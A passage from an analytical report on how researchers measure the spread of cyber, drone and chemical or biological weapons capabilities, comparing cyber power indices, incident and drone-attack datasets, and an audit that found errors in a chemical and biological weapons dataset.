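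The scoring rule makes this worse, because each country gets the score of its highest-rated source. Armenia has a perceived score of 3, the same as South Korea, because of reports that hackers it sponsored flooded Azerbaijani websites with traffic in 2020, which takes little skill. Argentina's score of 2 depends on a 2011 assessment that it intended to build a cyberwarfare organisation, and the researchers found no later update. Evidence counts under this rule however old it is, although hacking tools may work for only months.

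The order of the levels is debatable too. A government that already uses bought spyware to read its critics' phones gets a 1, lower than the 2 given to a government still trying to build its own tools. Faesen and colleagues chose this order because they were mainly interested in operations that disrupt or destroy systems, and they treated spying as a possible precursor.

A declared rating can also change without any change in capability. Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) reports that in November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, confirmed that the country's National Cyber Force was conducting offensive operations. His confirmation did not change what Britain could do. Japan's declared score, by contrast, might not rise despite a change in its law. Japan scored 0 on both ratings in 2022, and in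 2025 it passed "active cyber defence" laws that let the authorities disrupt hostile infrastructure pre-emptively, according to The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*. Faesen and colleagues left ambiguous wording unscored, and they gave "active defence" as an example of how governments disguise offensive capabilities.

### Counting cyber commands

Military units are easier to count, because governments announce them and may even want rivals to notice. Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* counts military units tasked with carrying out computer network operations, and finds that the number rose from five in 2000 to 63 in 2017. This is not a world total, because it covers only the 95 countries that appear as victims in a list of cyber operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. CSO Online,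 a trade news site, reports that 10 countries had operational cyber commands in 2007 and 61 had them in 2015, about two-thirds of them outside NATO.

Both counts rise from a handful to about 60, but a unit can meet Craig's definition without being able to attack anyone. A team that only protects the army's own networks seems to qualify. Kerttunen concludes in *Military Cyber Capabilities in War and Society* that few countries can support combat operations with deployable cyber tools. Faesen and colleagues cite the Council on Foreign Relations' 2022 figure of 34 states suspected of sponsoring cyber operations since 2005, little more than half the number with commands. Undetected operations must explain part of the gap, but many commands are probably also mainly defensive or exist mostly on paper.

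Craig built a larger dataset, National Cyber Capabilities, for the doctoral thesis *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain* (2020). The dataset covers 194 states from 2000 to 2017 and separates latent from active capability, much as nuclear specialists separate the ability to build a bomb from having one. The latent indicators, which describe what a society could supply, include results at the international mathematics and programming olympiads, computer science publications and the number of software companies. The active indicators record whether and when a government set up a military network unit, a national team for responding to computer incidents, or a national cyber security strategy.

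Secrecy affects the latent indicators less, since olympiad results are public even for closed countries. But a country can have thousands of good programmers and a government that has never asked any of them to hack. Two of the three active indicators, the response team and the strategy, mainly measure defence.

*The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) counts a military organisation as a cyber force only if it is active-duty and has both the capability and the authority to direct computer network operations for strategic ends. It sorts these forces into nine types by combining three organisational models (branch, service and joint) with three scales of command (subordinated, sub-unified and unified). It also tracks each force's development through five stages, from pre-adoption to full implementation.

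The extra detail captures changes that a yes-or-no list would miss. The United States created its Cyber Command in 2010 and later made it an independent command, but a list of countries with cyber commands would not show the change. Blessing dates it to 2017, when President Trump ordered it, but it took effect in May 2018, so even a well-documented change in the most open of the major cyber powers has two possible dates.

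A country that reorganises its cyber forces can also be miscounted as a new entrant. Blessing lists Britain among the states that established a cyber command in 2013. Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) describes a new British command that brings the country's cyber, electromagnetic and information operations under a single structure. A count based on press releases would wrongly include Britain as a new entrant in 2025. Counts of new commands are useful evidence of spread only if the compiler has checked that each country had none before.

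### The private market

Craig and Blessing both require a military organisation, so they miss governments that buy spyware for their police or domestic intelligence services. Vendors sell access to phones and computers as a service, so customers need money more than skilled hackers. Faesen and colleagues give Bahrain, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico, Thailand and Uzbekistan a declared score of 0 because they have announced no offensive capability, and a perceived score of 1 because outside sources indicate that they have obtained or used spyware.

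Researchers can track vendors of hacking tools because the vendors have to find customers. In 2021 the Atlantic Council published a dataset of firms that market interception or intrusion software and had attended arms fairs or ISSWorld, a surveillance trade fair, over the previous twenty years. Attendance shows which firms were looking for buyers, and where, even when every contract is secret, but it doesn't show who bought. Confirming a customer takes other evidence, such as a leaked contract or traces on a victim's phone. Still, knowing which vendors sought buyers in a region helps researchers decide where to look, and it shows that governments there no longer need to develop the capability themselves.

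The Atlantic Council's later work, *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), maps 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 are spyware vendors. The rest are mostly subsidiaries, suppliers, partners, holding companies, investors (95) and named individuals. The ownership data help avoid double counting, because vendors change their names and move between countries, and a list based on company names alone could count one firm as two.

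The market record is weakest for the most advanced tools. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, reports that zero-day exploitation is becoming more difficult, expensive and opaque. Since 2016 China has channelled the East Asian zero-day market towards its own military and intelligence services, partly to keep discoveries from the United States. Discoveries sold this way never appear at a trade fair, so a market dataset could show rapid spread among buyers of commercial spyware while missing most activity involving the most advanced tools.

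### The National Cyber Power Index

The best-known ranking comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, rank 30 states on eight objectives: surveillance, defence, control of information, foreign intelligence, commercial growth, destructive attack, setting international norms and amassing wealth. They first rescale each of 29 capability indicators so that the highest state gets the top mark and the lowest gets zero:

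rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For each objective k they average the relevant indicators into a capability score C, multiply it by an intent score I between 0 and 1, and add up the results:

index = C₁I₁ + C₂I₂ + … + C₈I₈

The intent scores come largely from published strategies, official statements and attacks that others have publicly attributed to the state. The formula multiplies capability by intent for each objective, so a state that reveals little about its intent scores lower. A state with a capability of 80 and a visible intent of 0.3 scores 24 on an objective, while one with a capability of 50 and an intent of 0.8 scores 40. Voo and colleagues say that deliberately opaque states will rank too low, and they suspect China, Israel, Iran and North Korea of hiding the most.

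The index includes an indicator only if real data exist for at least 21 of the 30 states. Missing values are estimated from states with similar populations, economies or geography, or from related indicators. The figures for the size of military cyber staff are estimates for nine states, including North Korea. North Korea has few close peers, and an estimate based on countries of similar size and wealth would probably be far too low, given how much hacking other governments attribute to it.

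It is hard to tell from changes in the ranking whether hacking capability has spread. Between 2020 and 2022, Iran rose from 22nd to 10th and Ukraine from 29th to 12th. Ukraine's capability rank improved by only two places, and most of its rise came from intent. The 2022 edition also scored the wealth objective for the first time, which helped Iran, and drew on a second database of attacks. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored anything for wealth. Russia scored zero because the index does not count the ties between the Russian state and criminal ransomware gangs. Voo and colleagues warn against treating the two editions as a trend.

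### Two countries, six measures

Whether Israel or Brazil ranks higher varies from measure to measure. The ranks below are out of 58 states for Faesen and colleagues and 30 for Voo and colleagues.

| Source | Measure | Israel | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faesen and colleagues | Declared capability | joint 9th | joint 1st |
| Faesen and colleagues | Perceived capability | joint 1st | joint 11th |
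| Voo and colleagues | Offensive capability | 23rd | 9th |
| Voo and colleagues | Offensive intent | 4th | 28th |
| Voo and colleagues | Offence, capability times intent | 9th | 24th |
| Voo and colleagues | All eight objectives | 19th | 30th |

Israel ranks 23rd for offensive capability, behind Malaysia and Switzerland, which is hard to believe of a country widely credited with helping to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant in a cyberattack. The rank is better read as a measure of Israeli secrecy. *Ranking National Cyber Power* (Schneier, 2020) lists Israel 11th overall in the 2020 edition. Two years later Israel had fallen to 19th, though nothing suggests that its hackers got worse in the meantime.

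The two teams' scores for Brazil are harder to reconcile. Both teams read official strategy documents, but Faesen and colleagues give Brazil's disclosures the same rating as those of the United States, while Voo and colleagues put its offensive intent near the bottom. The teams may have read different documents, or read the same ones and disagreed about what counts as an acknowledgement.

Whether the United States leads depends on the measure. Voo and colleagues rank it first for offensive capability. But the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that Russia and China had each assigned significantly more military cyber forces to offensive operations than the United States had (reported in Pomerleau 2022, *Russia and China devote more cyber forces to offensive operations than US*).

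### Whether to rank cyber power at all

Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, argues that scoring a whole country is "often a political act", and that mistakes are more likely when the concept lacks a rigorous definition. Measures of cyber power have not had the decades to mature that measures of older concepts such as democracy have had. Existing measures also differ in scope, which supports this argument. Erickson and Rasmussen, in *From Elements to Effects*, note that the Belfer index includes economic strength while the IISS assessment focuses on military and intelligence matters, and they criticise both for neglecting electricity and data.

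An index can also influence what it measures. Voo and colleagues write that debates about cyber power have led some governments to measure their own capabilities more carefully. A government could also raise its ranking with little effort by publishing a strategy that mentions more objectives.

Ruohonen still thinks such indices are worth building because much of the criticism would apply equally to many other empirical sciences, researchers can correct mistakes, and policymakers need some basis for comparing countries. The absence of indices had also held back comparative research. Ruohonen used the Belfer data partly because the compilers had published the separate variables and most of their sources, so he could discard the overall score and use narrower measures, such as military cyber staff and the age of a country's cyber command.

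Using the components separately would avoid the worst problem with the rankings, which is that a single number hides whether a state is weak, passive or merely quiet. It would still not show how capability changes over time. The Belfer Center now describes the index as a past project in its *2025 Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025), and a later edition of the HCSS monitor uses seven levels instead of six, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of 2022. The longest yearly series are still the counts of military units by Craig and Blessing, which stop in 2017 and 2018.

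## Records of drone and cyber attacks, including those by armed groups

In 2016, Islamic State captured 18 military drones, including an American MQ-9 Reaper. A list of the group's holdings could have included the Reaper, but it did little with most of these aircraft except post boasts and threats on social media. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) reports that the group preferred to fly a Chinese hobby drone. By the spring of 2017, it was carrying out 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month.

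Datasets of attacks capture this difference because they record use. They also cover armed groups, which transfer and possession records mostly miss.

### From a news report to an entry

Compilers of incident datasets start from public reports, such as news stories, government statements and security companies' technical write-ups of break-ins they have investigated. They then decide whether each event meets their inclusion rule, who was responsible and how serious it was.

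Cyber incident databases often differ in how they treat failed attacks. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a project led by Heidelberg University, includes an incident only if the attacker gained access to data, tampered with a system or put it out of action. It counts a foiled attack only if the attacker had at least got into the network (EuRepoC, 2023). *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, 2026) requires an identifiable victim and a visible effect, which excludes all unsuccessful intrusions. Under either rule, better defences lower the count even if attackers are as skilled as before.

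Severity scores measure damage, so a high score is weak evidence of a capable attacker. A patient theft of secrets using a zero-day may score lower than a crude program that wipes a hospital's computers. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID) grades incidents from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass deaths, and has none above 6. EuRepoC's *Methodology* bases its score on how long the incident and its effects lasted and how critical the target was.

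### Four collections of cyber incidents

DCID covers only operations between states that are active rivals, so a government that spies only on its own dissidents would not appear. Its compilers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say they limited it this way to keep the work manageable. They exclude criminal and other non-state incidents but mark cases that a third party initiated. Version 2.0 holds 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, up from 266 in the previous version. Espionage makes up 61% of them, simple disruption 28% and more serious damage to systems 10.7%. Each entry now comes with a technical report as well as a news article, which should raise precision but probably also removes incidents that nobody has analysed in public.

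The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* has no such restriction on victims. It covers publicly known operations since 2005 whose perpetrators appear to be linked to a state. It combines several existing lists with cases from the media, security companies and books. The Council's *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* reported that the tracker listed nearly 200 incidents and 16 suspected sponsors at launch.

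The rise since then to the 34 sponsors mentioned earlier includes states that took up hacking and states whose earlier hacking became known only later. Segal and Fendorf's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* lists the entries added or modified in one quarter of 2024. With a full set of such logs, an analyst could compare successive editions and adjust for late reporting.

Version 1.3 of EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, with 60 variables for each. It covers incidents with a political dimension, which can mean a political or state victim, a suspected state sponsor, a political motive, or a public political dispute about the attack. Since February 2023, the compilers have also included every attack on critical infrastructure, whoever was behind it. Counts after that date therefore include criminal attacks that the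 earlier rule would have excluded, and these have to be removed before looking for a trend.

| Dataset | Period | Includes | Leaves out | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCID 2.0 | 2000–2020 | Operations between rival states | Criminals and other non-state actors | 433 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Since 2005 | Operations with a suspected state sponsor | Attackers with no known link to a state | Nearly 200 at launch; 76 for 2019 alone |
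| EuRepoC 1.3 | 2000–2024 | Political incidents; from 2023, all attacks on critical infrastructure | Much ordinary crime | 3,416 |
| Maryland 2.0 | Since 2014 | Any event with an identifiable victim and a visible effect | Failed intrusions | 16,382 |

The Maryland database has 38 times as many entries as DCID, and crime accounts for much of the gap. Harry and colleagues attribute 74.5% of their events to criminals.

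Measuring spread requires a count of attackers, which none of these totals provides. In *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield*, the security company Recorded Future identified at least 20 actors in 13 countries conducting cyber operations in 2025, in addition to those in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Including those four, at least 17 countries had such actors in one year, half the number that the Council on Foreign Relations has recorded since 2005. A yearly count like this would track spread better than a running total, which can never fall.

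### Naming the attacker

EuRepoC added 187 operations to its database in the first quarter of 2026, and 92 of them had no attribution, according to *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and colleagues, 2026). Drone records can identify the attacker just as rarely. A dataset of 221 cartel drone incidents in Mexico attributes 136 of them (62%) to unidentified criminal groups, the trade site DroneXL (2026) reports.

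Missing group names also make the remaining data easy to misread. DroneXL credits one cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, with roughly 12.6% of attributed attacks. The cartel's 28 incidents between 2023 and 2025 make up 12.7% of all 221 incidents but 33% of the 85 with a named group.

Investigators sometimes blame different groups for the same attack. After an attack on Polish energy companies, Poland's prime minister blamed groups tied to Russian intelligence. The national cyber response team found that the attackers' infrastructure strongly resembled that of Static Tundra, a group that US authorities link to Russia's domestic intelligence service. The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence and had attacked Ukrainian energy companies in 2015 and 2016. Either attribution would put Russia on a list of capable states, but the choice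 between them would change a list of organisations able to attack a power grid. EuRepoC publishes attributions in a separate file, where one incident can have several rows, so users can see such disagreements.

States also pose as independent groups. In 2015, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, and the first reports blamed a group affiliated with terrorists. Months later, it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. In early 2026, a supposed activist group, Handala, claimed responsibility for about half of the incidents that EuRepoC linked to Iran. The FBI has since classified it as acting for Iran's intelligence ministry. Either group would have been a false positive on a list of non-state actors with advanced hacking skills.

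### Which victims and attackers come to light

Much of what researchers know about hacking comes from companies that sell protection against it. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that these companies study only some threats and publish on only some of those, giving priority to sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. Civil society organisations, which cannot afford high-end protection, tend to go unmentioned. According to *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, news outlets then choose stories from the companies' reports to suit their audiences. A government that uses bought spyware against local journalists is therefore much less likely to appear in a dataset than one that breaks into an American defence contractor.

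The Council on Foreign Relations says its cyber operations tracker over-reports incidents in countries where English is widely spoken, which is why most of the victims it lists are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and India.

The Maryland database allows a rough estimate of how much a narrow set of sources misses. Until the end of 2024, its compilers searched a fixed list of outlets, and 48.8% of the events they found affected the United States. In January 2025 they added a service that monitors news in more than 65 languages, and the US share fell to 36.9%. The number of events elsewhere for each US event therefore rose from 1.05 to 1.71. If the true mix did not change and coverage of the United States did not improve, the old method was missing nearly two in five of the foreign events that the new one finds. Some of the change may be real, since the two shares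 come from different years, but Harry and colleagues also think better coverage is the likely explanation. In EuRepoC's additions for the first quarter of 2026, which draw on many European newspapers, the US share was 24%.

The one-sided reporting that distorts the HCSS ratings of hacking capability also distorts incident records. The main exception among security companies is Kaspersky, a Russian company that has exposed several Western operations few others reported. Chinese companies have only recently started to do the same. Pangu Lab's published analysis of a backdoor it attributed to the US National Security Agency was only the second time a Chinese company had publicly accused a US intelligence agency of hacking, according to OODA Loop.

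Commercial interests may also keep attackers' names out of public reports. Breached.company's *Shadow Campaigns*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that executives at the American security company Palo Alto Networks removed the attacker's name from a report in February 2026. The report described break-ins at more than 70 government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. If the account is right, a dataset based on that report would list one of the largest espionage campaigns in years without a perpetrator.

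DCID acknowledges that US government personnel contributed to it and that the resulting bias can only be moderated. It used the same public sources to find American operations as it did for other countries' operations, and claims to include more of them than earlier collections did. But those sources have the same slant, so the finding that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea sponsored 77% of suspected operations partly reflects who writes the reports. The bias matters less for listing which states have cyber capabilities than for estimating each state's share of activity, since one exposed operation is enough to put a state on the list.

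### Armed groups with drones

A search limited to military-grade drones finds three armed groups that have them: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all with Iranian support. Chávez and Swed also searched for incidents involving commercial and hobby drones, and their 2020 dataset has 40 groups, on every continent except Antarctica. The dataset includes plots and failed attempts as well as successes. One of the earliest incidents was in 1994, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spray the nerve agent sarin from a small remote-controlled helicopter.

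*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, by Chávez and Swed, covers 998 groups from 1995 to 2019, including groups without drones so that the two kinds could be compared. Chávez and Swed took their cases from the Global Terrorism Database, a record of terrorist attacks, and looked for signs of drone use in open sources such as research centres' profiles of each group. Ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor of having a drone programme. Groups were also more likely to have drones if they had Iranian sponsorship, a record of more intensive attacks or involvement in the drug trade. Earlier writing had described drone use as largely confined to Iranian-backed jihadists who held territory in the Middle East.

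Some of these associations may come from press coverage. Journalists write more about violent and well-connected groups, so researchers are more likely to find out about their drones. A small group that rarely attacks and flies a camera drone over an army post may never make the news. The link with network ties could also arise because groups with similar aims and enemies form alliances and buy drones without learning from one another. A newer study, summarised in HSToday's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones*, gives some further support for Iran's role. It used two other incident databases and found that state-sponsored groups, particularly those backed by Iran, had gone furthest in adopting drones, but it still relied on public reports.

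Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. That year, armed groups operated drones in at least 17 countries, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria.

ACLED says that the number of groups using drones has grown exponentially since 2020, but its figures for newcomers do not fit this. Of the 469 groups it counts, 58 started in 2025 and 411 started earlier. Even if 40 of the earlier groups, the number in Chávez and Swed's dataset, had started before the five-year window, the other 371 would average about 93 newcomers a year from 2021 to 2024, more than the 58 in 2025. The spread may have slowed because most of the groups able to use armed drones already did.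 The 2025 figure may also be low because ACLED published it on 11 December, when some groups' first attacks that year were probably still unknown.

Any group that attacks with drones must have them, so counts of groups that possess drones should be at least as high as counts of groups that use them. Yet *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024) put the number of non-state actors known to possess drones at just over 65, when ACLED's records probably already contained several hundred that had used them. The paper may have counted only well-known organisations, whereas ACLED includes gangs and militias. In a war fought by many local militias, the total depends heavily on whether each is counted as a separate group.

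Counts of attacks also differ. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two sets of figures for Colombia.

| Year | ACLED | Colombian defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

ACLED's total was 62% of the ministry's in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The share may have fallen because reporters stopped covering every attack once attacks became common, or because the ministry began to count more kinds of events.

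With two overlapping lists, it is possible to estimate how many events both have missed. Suppose one list has a events, the other has b, and m events appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, m/b, estimates the first list's recall, so

total ≈ a ÷ (m/b) = a × b / m

If 100 of Colombia's attacks in 2025 were on both lists (an invented number), ACLED's recall would be 100/333, or 30%, and the true total would be about 496. The two lists together would contain 382 attacks, so about 114 would be on neither. Real lists are rarely independent, because soldiers and reporters are both likely to record a large attack near a town. The overlap is then larger than chance would make it, and the estimated total is too low.

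### Holders that only an attack revealed

In March 2026, Google and several other security companies announced that a group with ties to the Russian state had acquired Coruna and DarkSword, two sophisticated toolkits for breaking into iPhones. Commercial surveillance vendors had developed both. The group used them against Ukraine's military sector and critical infrastructure. Chinese criminals who steal cryptocurrency had also been using the toolkits.

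Russia was already on any list of capable states, but the criminals were new holders. The usual inventories could not have included them because they have no cyber command, publish no strategy and do not attend trade fairs. The vendors' customer records might not have named them either, since Zettl-Schabath and colleagues think brokers resold the tools to various buyers. The discovery still came late, as the Russian group had acquired the toolkits in 2025 and the attackers had exploited the flaws for months before anybody announced it.

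Recorded attacks can also reveal states that have a capability. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Mexico were among the newcomers when the Council on Foreign Relations launched its cyber operations tracker. An operation shows that the capability works and that the attacker can obtain it when needed, but not whether the attacker built the tools or bought them.

### Quiet periods

Attack records contain little information about capabilities that an actor has not used, or has used only in ways that the compilers do not count. Islamic State began flying drones in 2013 to watch its enemies and dropped its first bomb from one in January 2017, so a dataset limited to bombings would put the start of its drone programme almost four years late. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites ACLED's record of 16 drone incidents since 2014 involving Islamic State West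 Africa Province, an affiliate in the Lake Chad region. Ten were attacks and the rest were surveillance or intelligence gathering.

UCDP (2022), a dataset of drone events from Uppsala University, includes only events that its compilers can link to a conflict or a campaign of violence against civilians already in the university's records. It would therefore omit drone use by a lone plotter or a gang outside any recorded conflict.

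A group can stop attacking and keep the ability to attack, which is probably true of both La Nueva Familia Michoacana and the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). La Nueva Familia Michoacana had six recorded drone incidents in 2023, 20 in 2024 and two in 2025. Of the 20 in 2024, 15 took place within 72 hours in March. Over three years, NoName057(16) carried out a large share of the attacks in EuRepoC's data that flood websites with traffic, but it carried out only one in the first quarter of 2026.

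Wartime attacks are better evidence of what an actor can do, because the actor has less reason to hold back. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, EuRepoC recorded a significant increase in Iranian operations, many of them destructive or designed to attract attention. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Iran's capabilities had proved comparatively limited, which is a useful correction to its high ranking in the Belfer index. But Iran might also have been saving its best access to networks for later, or spying in networks where nobody had yet detected it.

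## An audit of one weapons dataset and the errors it found

The fullest test of a weapons dataset so far is Poor Toulabi's review of every entry in a dataset on chemical and biological weapons. The political scientists Horowitz and Narang (2014) compiled the dataset for *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* to test the old idea that states want these weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. Poor Toulabi traced their claims to the original source where he could, and added histories, declassified documents and international inspectors' reports that they had not used. He found far fewer programmes than they had.

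| States that | Original, 1945–2000 | Recount, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

Part of the gap comes from the starting dates. The recount begins in 1946, and seven of the 31 original possessors of chemical weapons, including Germany, Japan and Poland, have entries that end in 1945. Of the other 24, Poor Toulabi removed six (East Germany, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and Vietnam) and added Myanmar. That makes 19, one more than the total in his text. His table of pursuers also has one more entry than his text reports.

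The list of pursuers was much less accurate. He removed 20 of its 33 states, and his table has five that the original lacked. If his table is right, the original list had a precision of 39% (13 of 33) and a recall of 72% (13 of 18).

Some states that stayed on the list had the wrong dates. Horowitz and Narang list Chile as pursuing chemical weapons from 1988 to 1993. Poor Toulabi found a programme in 1975 and 1976, when the secret police made small quantities of the nerve agent sarin, but found nothing later.

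### From allegation to entry: Afghanistan

Horowitz and Narang list Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, and cite two works. One is *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. An appendix tallies the countries named in 11 earlier publications, three of which name Afghanistan. One called it a doubtful case, another reported only unproven allegations that Soviet troops had used chemicals there, and the third put it in a chart of countries reported to have chemical weapons.

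The agency warned that its lists were not "authoritative or comprehensive". Its main list included only countries that at least two-thirds of the 11 publications had named. That meant at least eight publications, so Afghanistan fell well short.

The other work, a 1991 handbook by Burck and Flowerree, found that the main accusation against the Afghan government was that it had let Soviet forces store and use chemical weapons against its opponents. Burck and Flowerree thought it highly unlikely that Afghanistan had a working capability of its own. The nearest thing to a starting date in their account comes from an Afghan colonel who defected and told a reporter in August 1982 about a chemical and biological warfare department created in 1981. That year doesn't match the entry, and many armies have such departments to protect their own troops.

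An accusation about Soviet conduct had thus become 13 years of Afghan pursuit. Poor Toulabi removed the entry.

### What officials meant by a chemical weapons state

Horowitz and Narang did not define pursuit or possession, so the meaning of each entry depended on its source. American officials used the terms loosely. In 1989 the head of the US arms control agency told senators that about 20 states had a chemical industry large enough to make a significant quantity of lethal agents, but that only five or six had stockpiled that much. Later that year Richard Clarke, an assistant secretary of state, told a conference that 22 nations had chemical weapons ready for use. Over the following days he and his deputy told reporters that the same 22 were suspected of either having the weapons or being able to have them. A compiler using these statements could list anywhere from five to 22 states.

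The dataset lists China as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, largely because American reports said that its industry could switch quickly to making them. China had declared two former weapons plants in 1997, and in 2011 the US State Department judged China's account of its old programme accurate.

Counting industrial capacity as possession also distorts later research. If a compiler lists states as holders because they have a large chemical industry, researchers who run statistical tests on the data will find that a large chemical industry leads states to hold chemical weapons.

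### One source counted many times

Algeria's entry for chemical weapons cites two sources. The first mentions "possible development" without further evidence, and the second cites the first. The dataset records Kazakhstan as a possessor based on one line in a list prepared for Congress, which mentions that the country had reportedly kept some Soviet stocks.

Counting copies as independent reports can make a doubtful programme look probable. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of having a programme, and a report of one is three times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not (both numbers are invented). The odds start at 1 to 9. One report triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Three independent reports triple them three times, to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability is still 25%.

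Identical dates can show that entries share a source. The dataset lists eight states as pursuing chemical weapons from 1988 to 1993, and four as pursuing biological weapons over the same years. Poor Toulabi traced these entries mainly to the Office of Technology Assessment's tallies, which give no dates for any country's programme.

### Reliance on one government

Many of the chains lead back to the US government. Horowitz and Narang explained that they preferred US government data when sources disagreed because it presumably reflected intelligence. This is reasonable, because a government with satellites and informants may know of programmes that historians cannot document for decades. They noted beside some entries that a reader could code the state as not pursuing, because the evidence rested on the congressional tally, but they kept those states in their statistical tests.

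Outsiders cannot check such assessments, and the assessments change. An American intelligence report covering early 2000 stated as fact that Iran had stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons. The report for the first half of 2003 called this "likely", the next one said that Iran "may have" stockpiled them, and from 2004 the reports no longer mentioned a stockpile. The dataset lists Iran as possessing chemical weapons from 1984 to 2000, while Poor Toulabi's recount gives 1987 to 1991.

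Horowitz and Narang, rather than the government, made at least one of the errors. They list Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, although the American inspectors' final report, which they cite, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

Poor Toulabi also blames the errors on analysts' assumption that these weapons are bound to spread. He argues that analysts who assume this treat uncertainty as grounds for suspicion and would rather overstate a threat than look naive. That would explain why so many of the mistaken entries were for poorer countries, though his evidence for the motive is weaker than his evidence for the mistakes.

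### Three versions of the same data

The dataset exists in three versions that do not agree. Horowitz and Narang printed one in the article and put another, with citations, in an online supplement. The dates in these two differ by a year or two for a handful of countries. The third, the file they used for the statistics, has different dates for seven countries and omits the programmes of seven more. For example, it does not list France or South Africa as possessors of chemical weapons.

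Poor Toulabi could reproduce the published results from the third version. Some results weakened when he ran the same calculations on the tables printed in the article, before he had corrected any entries. In the simplest model, states pursuing nuclear weapons had been 2.3 times as likely to start pursuing biological weapons, a statistically significant difference. With the printed tables, the figure fell to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

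### What the corrected data did to the findings

These figures are hazard ratios, which compare the chance that a state will begin pursuing a given weapon in a given year if it has not already done so. A hazard ratio of 2 for nuclear pursuit means that this chance is twice as high for states pursuing nuclear weapons as for similar states that are not, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as high. The results in the table control for wealth, alliances, treaty membership, borders and domestic unrest. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

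| Link | As published | With the article's printed tables | With the recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear possession → chemical pursuit | near 0* | near 0* | 1.4 |
| Nuclear pursuit → chemical pursuit | 4.8* | 5.0* | 3.0 |
| Nuclear possession → biological pursuit | near 0* | near 0* | 2.0 |
| Nuclear pursuit → biological pursuit | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The ratios near zero were the main support for the idea that chemical and biological weapons are a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, because they seemed to show that a state with the bomb almost never pursues either. Poor Toulabi found a simpler explanation. The nuclear states in the data already had chemical weapons when they got the bomb, and most already had biological weapons, so they could not start pursuing what they held.

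A group with very few members left to observe can easily produce a ratio of zero. Suppose only 40 years of observation remain for nuclear states without chemical weapons, and other states start a chemical programme about once every 200 years of observation. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect 0.2 new programmes in those 40 years, so seeing none would be unsurprising. The estimated ratio of the two rates would still be zero, and the usual margins of error are unreliable when one group has no events.

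After the recount, none of the four links is significant. Poor Toulabi calls this strong evidence against the substitute idea, but the results support that claim better for biological weapons than for chemical ones. His margin of error for nuclear possession and chemical pursuit implies a 95% range from about 0.2 to 11, so having nuclear weapons might cut a state's interest in chemical weapons by four-fifths or multiply it by about 11. For biological pursuit the range is about 0.8 to 5, which rules out a large fall.

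His summary also omits an exception. In the simplest model, which leaves out the other factors, states pursuing nuclear weapons were 2.6 times as likely to start pursuing biological ones, a significant result.

States with chemical weapons remained much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, with a ratio of 14 in the fuller model. Members of the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons were much less likely to start pursuing those weapons (ratios of 0.09 and 0.21), although the original data had shown no significant effect. But states that don't want the weapons have little reason not to join, so the treaties may explain only part of the difference.

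### Friendly states that the records miss

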